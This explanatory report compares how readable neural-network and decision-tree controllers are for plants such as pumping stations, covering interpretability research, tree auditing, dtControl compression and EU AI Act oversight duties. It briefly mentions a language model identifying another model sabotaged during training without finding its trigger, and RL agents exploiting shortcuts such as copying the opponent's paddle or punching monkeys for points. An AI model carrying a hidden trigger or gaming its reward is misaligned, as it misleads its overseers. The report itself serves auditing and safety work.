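A second network starts at full speed and subtracts 40 points for each metre of water above a certain level, until the speed reaches zero. With 5 m of water and no demand, both of its units are on, while both of the original network's units are off. A correct description of one network's units would be wrong for the other, even though no operator could tell the two networks apart by watching the pump.

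Trained networks can also produce the same answers by different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second algorithm, called "Pizza", that some transformers use instead of the "Clock" when they learn addition on a circle.

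A single network may have more than one plausible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network that determines whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a program to list every possible circuit in it, and the researchers also listed 56 logical formulas for the task. They found competing explanations that met the usual criteria for a good one.

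### From 10 parameters to 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has tested how large a network can be before full understanding fails. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
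|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

For the 10-parameter network, the researchers divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions, each with its own linear formula, and checked the formulas one by one. From the weights alone, they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For the 32-parameter network, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so this approach was not feasible for the 432-parameter network.

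The researchers instead looked for units with recognisable functions. One unit holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. They could describe 5 of the 16 hidden units in this way, but most of the other 11 had too many strong connections. They used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that was 99 percent accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in their own design.

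This is discouraging for the pumping-station network, which has 484 parameters. But the 432-parameter network uses its weights ten times in a row, once for each number in the list, so its calculation is much deeper. ARC also sets a very high standard for a full explanation, which must predict the network's accuracy from its weights and must not rely on more unexplained coincidences than training could have produced. An operator could benefit from much less, such as knowing which units respond to a nearly empty tank.

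ARC wants software to produce such estimates automatically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights, using less computation than running them on many examples. The accompanying post, *mechanistic estimation for wide random mlps*, describes this as part of a "base case" and predicts that trained networks will be much harder.

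### Training for fewer connections

Ordinary training does not reward readable mechanisms. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI so that most weights were zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

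One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (units or similar components) and 9 connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model failed as predicted when they tested it, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

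The researchers chose three circuits to examine by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some units in the more complex circuits still served several purposes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which is impractical for a leading language model but might be practical for a pump controller.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary networks. A sparse network with thousands of units may therefore be easier to understand than a dense one with 32, because each of its units has only a few connections to trace.

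### Language models that read weights

Language models may take over some of the expert work. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify, from their raw weights, what small networks were trained to do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In each of three runs, both models correctly named the game that each of four networks played. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

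The models learned this mostly from the first layer, whose weights show where each kind of object appears on the board. A person can see the same thing in a simple heat map. On three newly invented games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the mechanics, such as which action does what. In 10 of 10 runs, it also identified a small language model that had been sabotaged during training, but it never found the input that triggered the bad behaviour. An operator with a similar result for a controller would know that it had a fault but not which state would trigger it.

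Results were much better for a network that Astra had written to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. Astra set the weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 are nonzero. Without running the network, Astra translated it into Python in about four minutes, and Opus 5.5 separately did the same in about six. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They show that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there, and ignores the bricks.

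This network has 42 times as many weights as the pumping-station network, but it is readable because its weights implement a plan. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as programs in network form and reports that a single ordinary training update eliminated most of one network's success. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports using the approach to steer a real tractor. Engineers who can state the rule that clearly may not need a network. Goworek and colleagues found that language models scored higher when they wrote a game-playing strategy as ordinary code.

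Reading trained networks remains less reliable. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Opus 5.5 mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for ones trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle photos. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks. The best scored 0.93 out of 1 for reading weights but only 0.57 on the repairs it attempted. The Claude models did no better than chance at telling impossible repairs from difficult ones.

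### Checking an explanation against the network

If a network has few possible inputs, a program can compare it with an explanation on every one. Otherwise, researchers usually intervene inside the network, as Nanda and colleagues did. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions this takes. Let D be the average evidence that one intervention provides against the closest alternative that would make the explanation false, and let α be the accepted risk of endorsing a false explanation. The test then needs an average of at least

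ln(1/α) / D interventions.

With a risk of 5 percent and D = 0.01, the number of interventions is about 300. If the interventions don't reach the part of the network where the alternatives differ, D is zero and no number of interventions will distinguish them.

In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about mechanisms. Most were narrow claims about which few components carry a particular answer, and confirming them is much easier than explaining everything a network does.

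Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a stricter test, in which an explanation has to help prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their short explanation is that the network gives much more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight. A good explanation should allow a proof that takes far less computation than trying all 16.8 million inputs.

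| Basis of the proof | Computer operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Dividing the network into its main parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof that relies more on the explanation is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee, because the explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights. These hardly matter in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. By this standard, even a correct account of a very simple network can be noticeably incomplete.

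### Explanations and branches

The arithmetic behind a network's decision is as exact as a branch in a decision tree, but an interpretation of that arithmetic, such as "this unit detects a burst main", has to be shown to be true. A branch doesn't need this check because it is itself the computation.

The tree loses much of this advantage when the operator wants to understand the whole model. Someone who reads a hundred branches of the 705,432-leaf tree and concludes that it trips when at least 11 sensors read high has also proposed an explanation, which could be wrong for other leaves. A person still has to think of such an explanation, although software can then check it more easily than most claims about networks.

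Anyone who knows a little algebra can verify the pump network's rule about target and shortfall in a minute, and the rule conveys the overall behavior better than any number of branches from a large tree that approximates the same ramp. Researchers have found similarly complete explanations for networks with a handful of units and for networks built to a plan. For an ordinary trained controller with 484 parameters, an engineer can currently expect response plots, a list of influential readings and perhaps an explanation of some of the units.

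A complete explanation can also replace the network. If engineers translate a network controller into a short program and prove that both give the same output in every permitted state, they can install the program instead.

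## Can operators audit a controller with thousands of branches?

An auditor has to judge whether each action is right for every state that leads to it, and examine enough branches to draw a conclusion about the whole controller. This takes a few days for a tree with a few hundred branches and years for one with 100,000. Reading only a sample is a poor substitute when faults are rare.

### How long a full reading takes

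A balanced tree with 100,000 leaves has branches of about 17 tests. If an auditor takes five seconds to read each test and 35 seconds to decide whether the action makes sense, each branch takes two minutes. The whole tree takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. A million-leaf tree would take about twenty years. Neighbouring branches share most of their tests, so reading them in order saves some time, but the auditor must still judge each action separately.

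Auditors might instead read 300 branches drawn at random, which takes ten hours. If a share p of all branches is faulty, the chance that none of the 300 is faulty is

(1 − p)^300.

If 1 percent of the branches are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in the sample is about 5 percent. Auditors who find none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the branches are faulty, which is up to 1,000 branches in this tree.

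Auditors must read far more branches to find a fault when few are faulty. If ten of the 100,000 branches are faulty, they must read about 26,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one is faulty, they must read 95,000 for the same chance.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every fault they see. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, people looking for an unusual property in a tree of at most 11 leaves answered wrongly more than a quarter of the time. If auditors notice three faults out of four and find none in a sample of 300 leaves, the tree could still have about 1,300 faulty branches.

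### Branches that the controller rarely uses

Auditors could also draw 300 decisions from the plant's log and read the branches that produced them. If they find no faults, they can say with the same confidence that faulty branches handle at most about 1 percent of decisions. This method is more useful for judging everyday performance, but auditors learn almost nothing from it about branches that the plant rarely uses.

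If a controller makes one decision a minute, a branch that it uses on average once in a million decisions comes up about every two years. A trial of that length has a 37 percent chance of never using the branch, and a trial would have to last almost six years to have a 95 percent chance of using it at least once.

A large tree may have many rarely used branches that nobody has checked. If 1,000 of them each handle one decision in a million, together they handle one in a thousand. A controller that makes more than 1,000 decisions a day would then act on an unchecked branch more than once a day on average, and operators would regularly see behavior that nobody had checked.

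Rare branches also tend to be used together. A burst main can push the pressure, flow and tank level outside their usual ranges at once, and the controller may then use dozens of unfamiliar branches in an hour. Accidents are most likely in these states, so auditing only the frequently used branches misses the ones that matter most for safety.

### How large real controllers are

Many published tree controllers for plant equipment are small enough to read in full. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) evaluated trees with 3 to 31 tests. The largest has 32 leaves, which would take about an hour to audit at two minutes per leaf. The paper compared full trees, in which every branch has the same length, with uneven trees, which could grow deeper where this helped. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the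 original controller's performance than full trees with the same number of tests.

The distilled tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* has 100 leaves, which would take a little over three hours to audit. It controls a standard test grid with 14 buses (connection points), while a national grid has thousands.

An and colleagues trained a decision tree to control heating and cooling in each of two simulated buildings. The tree for the Pittsburgh building had 599 leaves and the tree for the Tucson building had 1,646. At about two minutes per leaf, a full audit would take 20 hours for the first and 55 hours for the second. Either audit is manageable before installation, but few building managers would want to repeat it often.

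These trees may also be larger than necessary. An and colleagues found that control performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, but the trees kept growing with more examples. A tree fitted to 100 examples needs at most 100 leaves. However, the researchers measured performance in only one simulated January, so the extra leaves might still matter in unusual weather.

Some grid controllers have tests that are harder to read. *Enhanced oblique decision tree enabled policy extraction* (2022) describes a decision tree for load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to prevent a voltage collapse. The tree is meant to explain a neural network's decisions to the dispatchers who have the final say, or to replace the network on devices with little computing power. An oblique tree tests weighted sums of readings, so a dispatcher can't compare each threshold with a single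 gauge. Two minutes per branch may not be enough for such a tree, especially during an emergency.

### Compressing a controller with dtControl

Much larger trees come from software that calculates a controller instead of learning one by trial and error. The software divides the plant's states into a fine grid and works out which actions are safe in each cell, producing a table that can have millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that turns such tables into decision trees. Unlike a distilled tree, each of these trees must match the original controller in every state, so that any proof about the table still holds.

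An exact tree can still be huge, but the table often permits several actions in the same state, and choosing just one of them can make the tree smaller. Suppose the table permits pump speeds of 30 or 60 percent in one state of a tank, 60 or 100 in another, and only 60 in a third. A tree that keeps every option needs three leaves, but a tree that always chooses 60 needs only one.

dtControl uses this freedom while it builds the tree. At each node, it counts how often each action is permitted among the remaining states and gives every state its most common permitted action. If all the states now have the same action, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise, dtControl splits them with a test and counts again on each side.

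The table shows the results for five of the ten controllers in the study, with reading times at two minutes per branch.

| Controller | Branches in exact tree | Time to read | Branches with one action per state | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage converter | 136 | 4.5 hours | 5 | 10 minutes |
| Road traffic | 6,287 | 210 hours | 98 | 3 hours |
| Heating for ten rooms | 8,649 | 288 hours | 4 | 8 minutes |
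| Truck with trailer | 169,195 | 5,640 hours | 21,598 | 720 hours |
| Aircraft | 456,929 | 15,231 hours | not applicable | not applicable |

In the heating example, only two of the ten rooms have heaters. The compressed tree switches each heater on when one particular room is at or below 20.625 degrees, and ignores the other eight temperatures. A reader can therefore see that the controller is a pair of thermostats and that the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten.

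The aircraft controller already had one action per state, so this method could not shorten it. Ashok and colleagues reduced the truck's tree to 12,611 branches by allowing tests on weighted sums, but it was still far too large to read. These two controllers may need complicated rules, or their rules may be simple when written in terms of a quantity the trees can't test.

### When compression removes too much

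A short tree may be safe but useless. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should, if possible, stay close behind it. The original table has about 300,000 lines, and the tree that represents it exactly has 987 nodes. Choosing one action per state reduces the tree to three nodes, but the resulting controller, which never crashes, slows the car to its minimum speed instead of staying close to the car in front.

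The researchers then supplied tests based on the equations of motion, which relate speed, distance and braking. With these tests, a tree of only 11 nodes kept all the permitted actions and the best possible performance. A water engineer could similarly let a tree test how many minutes of supply remain in the tank, instead of approximating this with hundreds of separate tests on level and demand. dtControl 2.0 lets experts add such formulas, inspect the tree, and retrain part of it without changing the rest.

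Choosing one action per state can also break guarantees about reaching a goal. Suppose a controller must eventually fill a tank, and in one state it may either pump or wait. A tree that always waits in that state might never fill the tank, even though waiting once is allowed. Ashok and colleagues note this problem and suggest computing the original controller so that every permitted action makes progress.

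Reading a compressed tree can reveal errors that a proof misses. In the 2020 study, a tiny tree for the cruise control slowed the car when the car ahead was far away. This made no sense, and the researchers traced it to a mistake in their model of the system. The controller was provably correct for that model, so no proof based on it would have exposed the mistake.

Decision diagrams can also shorten these controllers. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues added them to dtControl in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), and the diagrams were no larger than the trees in half of the cases.

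### The Pong audit

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a serious fault in a Pong controller by reading a branch of its decision tree. They had trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, then distilled it into the tree, whose inputs were quantities such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects.

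In one ordinary game state, the branch depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights was more than 99 percent, so copying the opponent worked almost as well as tracking the ball.

The researchers confirmed the fault by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The controller's score fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary deep networks that played from the screen image. Heat maps of the areas important to these networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so someone relying on the maps would have concluded that the networks were tracking the ball.

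The researchers fixed the controller by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

This audit might have worked on a much larger tree, since it didn't require reading every branch, but the fault had to be common. Someone who reads ten branches at random has a 97 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 30 percent of the tree's branches, but a 1 percent chance of seeing one that affects one branch in a thousand. The Pong controller used the wrong object in normal play, so almost any audit of its everyday decisions had a good chance of finding the fault.

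The inputs' clear meanings also helped, as did the common knowledge that a Pong player should watch the ball. An engineer reading a pump controller may not know whether a test on yesterday's demand is a shortcut or a sensible way to forecast demand. Branches also often include redundant tests, so a suspicious input is only a reason to investigate. The researchers could settle the question by hiding the opponent, but plant engineers would need a good simulator to run a similar test.

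Soligo and colleagues found the same fault, a dependence on the opponent, without using a tree. They saw it in the connections of a network they had trained to be sparse. Both audits involved a short list of meaningful inputs, which let people notice the wrong one.

### Faults that no single branch contains

An auditor who judges one branch at a time will miss some faults, even after reading every branch. In the pump tree, when demand is 35 litres per second, the pump runs at full speed if the level is below 2 m and at 30 percent if it is just above. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they make the pump's speed change abruptly at 2 m.

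Suppose demand is 35 litres per second, and the pump delivers 60 at full speed and 18 at 30 percent. Below 2 m, the pump runs at full speed and the tank gains 25 litres per second, so the level rises past the threshold. Above 2 m, the pump runs at 30 percent and the tank loses 17 litres per second, so the level falls back. The pump keeps switching between the two speeds for as long as demand stays at 35, which could wear it out. To notice this, an auditor has to consider both branches and how the tank fills. Proofs of safety over time address this kind of question.

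Delfosse and colleagues describe a similar fault in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Punching monkeys earns more points, so controllers tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. Punching a nearby monkey is sensible in any one state, but the controller never climbs. This fault became obvious only when the researchers checked whether the controller completed the level.

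An and colleagues' results also show why checks on single decisions can be misleading. They estimated that the Pittsburgh tree kept the temperature in the comfortable range for the next 15 minutes in 94.6 percent of sampled states. A ten-hour working day has 40 such steps, so if the steps were independent, the chance of staying comfortable all day would be 11 percent. They are not independent, because temperatures change slowly and failures probably cluster. The true figure could therefore be much higher, but nobody can work it out from the success rate of single decisions.

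Controllers are also harder to audit when they interact. Suppose two pumping stations feed the same main, and both respond to a drop in pressure by running at full speed. Either response would be fine alone, but together they might burst a pipe. If each station has a tree with 100,000 leaves, there are ten billion pairs of leaves, and reading either tree in full would not show which pairs are dangerous.

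### Auditing the tree again after retraining

Plants change, so their controllers need retraining, and an earlier audit may be of little use for the new tree. Suppose retraining changes only the first threshold of a 100,000-leaf tree, from 2.0 to 2.1 m. Every branch includes that test, so the written rule for every branch changes, although the controller's actions can differ only when the level is between 2.0 and 2.1 m.

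Retraining may also change which tests come first, because small differences in the data can produce a very different tree. The heat-pump researchers noticed a related instability during training when a program adjusted all the tests in a full tree at once. Changes near the root could greatly alter what the lower part of the tree did. They avoided this by building the tree in stages.

An operator that retrained a 100,000-leaf tree every month and wanted a full reading each time would need about 21 full-time auditors. A better approach is to compare each new tree's behaviour with the old one's. For each leaf of the old tree, software can find the leaves of the new tree that cover some of the same states and report those with a different action. Auditors would then read only the changes. There may still be thousands, but auditors can start with the ones that affect dangerous states.

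### XCON and the upkeep of readable rules

The expert system XCON is a useful test of whether people can maintain thousands of readable rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using it in 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the parts should fit together. Engineers wrote its if-then rules by hand, in terms of familiar things such as cabinets, cables and power supplies.

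XCON grew from fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980 to about 6,200 in 1987. That year, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half the rules changed every year as Digital introduced new products. That is about 12 changes per working day. XCON was a commercial success but needed a permanent team of specialists to keep it up to date.

The difficulty came mostly from how the rules worked together. Several rules could apply to the same situation, and the software chose among them by general principles, such as preferring the more specific rule. Adding a rule could therefore change when older rules took effect, even though their wording stayed the same. Digital eventually rewrote XCON using a method it had developed called RIME, which grouped the rules by task and made the order of the steps explicit.

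A decision tree avoids some of this trouble because only one branch applies to each state, so editing a leaf changes the action only in the states that reach it. But XCON's engineers could ask a colleague why a rule existed, whereas a threshold in a trained tree may have no reason behind it except the training data. XCON suggests that an organisation can maintain several thousand readable rules if it pays for the staff and organises the rules well, but it gives little reason to think that a plant with one part-time auditor could manage 100,000 branches.

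### Searching for dangerous branches

The most effective way to reduce the work is to have software search for the branches that matter. An and colleagues did this to enforce their two requirements for thermostat settings, one for buildings that are too warm and one for buildings that are too cold. For each leaf, their program does the following:

1. Start with all possible values of every input.
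2. Follow the branch from the root and narrow the ranges at each test.
3. Check whether the remaining ranges include states that are too warm or too cold.
4. If they do, check the setting at the leaf, and correct it if it breaks the requirement.

The Pittsburgh tree passed, but in the Tucson tree the program found 88 leaves, about 5 percent of the total, that did not heat the building properly when it was too cold. It set each one to the middle of the comfortable range. A random sample of 300 leaves would have included about 16 of the 88, enough to reveal the problem but not to repair the tree.

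The same search on a balanced tree with 100,000 leaves takes about 1.7 million comparisons, which a computer can do in a second or so. It covers rare branches as thoroughly as common ones. Engineers also have to check leaves that only partly overlap the dangerous states, such as a leaf for 19 to 21 °C when a building is too cold below 20 °C.

Operators can also search for branches that omit a particular test. In the Pong tree, software could have listed every branch that selects a move without testing the ball's position. Engineers at a pumping station might search for every branch that starts a pump without checking whether its outlet valve is open.

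This method catches only the problems that someone has thought to check for. None of An and colleagues' requirements, for example, would catch a controller that heats an empty building all weekend. Reading a modest random sample is still worthwhile, because an auditor may notice something odd that suggests a new search. The correction can also introduce new problems, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement setting ignores the risk of overshooting.

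### Pruning the tree

Another option is to make the tree smaller before anyone reads it. Ringer describes a method that removes branches and tests the controller after each step:

1. Run the controller and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward.
4. If the reward is still above a set minimum, keep the change. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

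The program records every change it keeps and its measured effect, so an auditor can review how the tree became smaller. On a version of the LunarLander task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. At two minutes per leaf, pruning to 32 leaves would reduce the audit from 34 hours to about one. A tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9, well below the 32-leaf tree, so it is worth testing many sizes.

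For infrastructure, the obvious danger is that the method removes rare branches first. Ringer recognises that some rarely visited nodes are crucial and relies on the reward test to protect them. The test works if removing a node noticeably reduces the average reward, but an emergency branch may be used too rarely to have that effect.

Suppose a test run lasts 1,000 decisions and normally scores 200, with a standard deviation of 90, about the same as for the 32-leaf tree. A branch that acts once in a million decisions affects one run in 1,000. If removing it lowers that run's score from 200 to −100, the average falls by only 0.3 points. Detecting such a small drop would take hundreds of thousands of runs, and the method is designed to allow larger ones.

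When a branch is removed, the controller treats the states that used it like their more common neighbours, so a burst main might get the same response as an ordinary morning peak. Engineers could reduce this risk by exempting emergency branches from pruning and by testing the smaller tree separately on simulated emergencies. They can always merge two neighbouring leaves with the same action, since this doesn't change what the controller does.

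### Readable rules over neural skills

A third way to give operators less to read is to have the rules choose broad tasks instead of individual actions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* does this with a system called NEXUS. In Seaquest, a submarine game, its rules choose a skill and a neural network carries it out. A language model uses the game's manual to help write the rules and the reward for each skill. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly use a decision tree to choose among a robot arm's learned skills.

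An auditor can read more of some versions of NEXUS than others. In the symbolic version, only one rule can apply at a time, so the rules fully determine the skill. In a mixed version, several rules may apply at once, for example when the submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is close. A trained network then chooses among the permitted skills, so the auditor can see which skills are possible but not which one the network will choose.

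A pumping station might have skills for filling a tank, saving energy and isolating a burst main. Operators would need only minutes to read the rules for choosing among them, and would probably find those rules more useful in an incident than a list of 17 tests. But they couldn't learn from the rules how the "isolate" skill moves the valves, so someone would still have to test or verify each skill's network. This may be easier than verifying one large controller, because each skill has a narrower purpose and a clearer definition of failure.

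### Language models that describe branches

Language models can turn a branch into plain sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled a controller into a tree, extracted the branch for the current state, and asked a language model to explain the action. They tested the explanations on 29 people, who had to predict the next move of a simulated search-and-rescue robot.

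The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a template-based description of the same branch. The explanations worked about as well as a human expert's, though people preferred the expert's. Most people evidently could not use the branch in its original form.

Participants could not reliably detect facts that the language model had made up. Basing the explanation on a branch made such errors much less common but didn't eliminate them. This is a serious problem for an audit because a fluent description could make a faulty branch sound reasonable. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the original conditions beside the description and using software to check that they match.

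A branch also describes only the current decision. In one set of tests where the robot was about to complete its immediate task, GPT-4 correctly predicted the robot's next action from the branch explanation in only 40 percent of cases. Better language models can't recover information that isn't in the branch, although they could read other branches.

An operator who has a description of each of 100,000 branches still has 100,000 descriptions to read. Today's language models are much stronger than those in the study, and the operator could use one to check every branch and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. This would help most with faults that nobody thought to search for. But if the model flags nothing, the operator needs to know how often it misses a fault. The operator could estimate this by planting known faults in a copy of the tree and counting how many the model flags.

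### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

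These duties apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

The Act does not require anyone to read every branch, and it does not favour trees over networks. An operator could not comply just by pointing out that each of 100,000 branches is readable, because the overseers might still not know the controller's limitations. They would be better prepared with a list of the dangerous actions that software has ruled out, a record of situations with little training data, and practice in taking manual control of the pumps.
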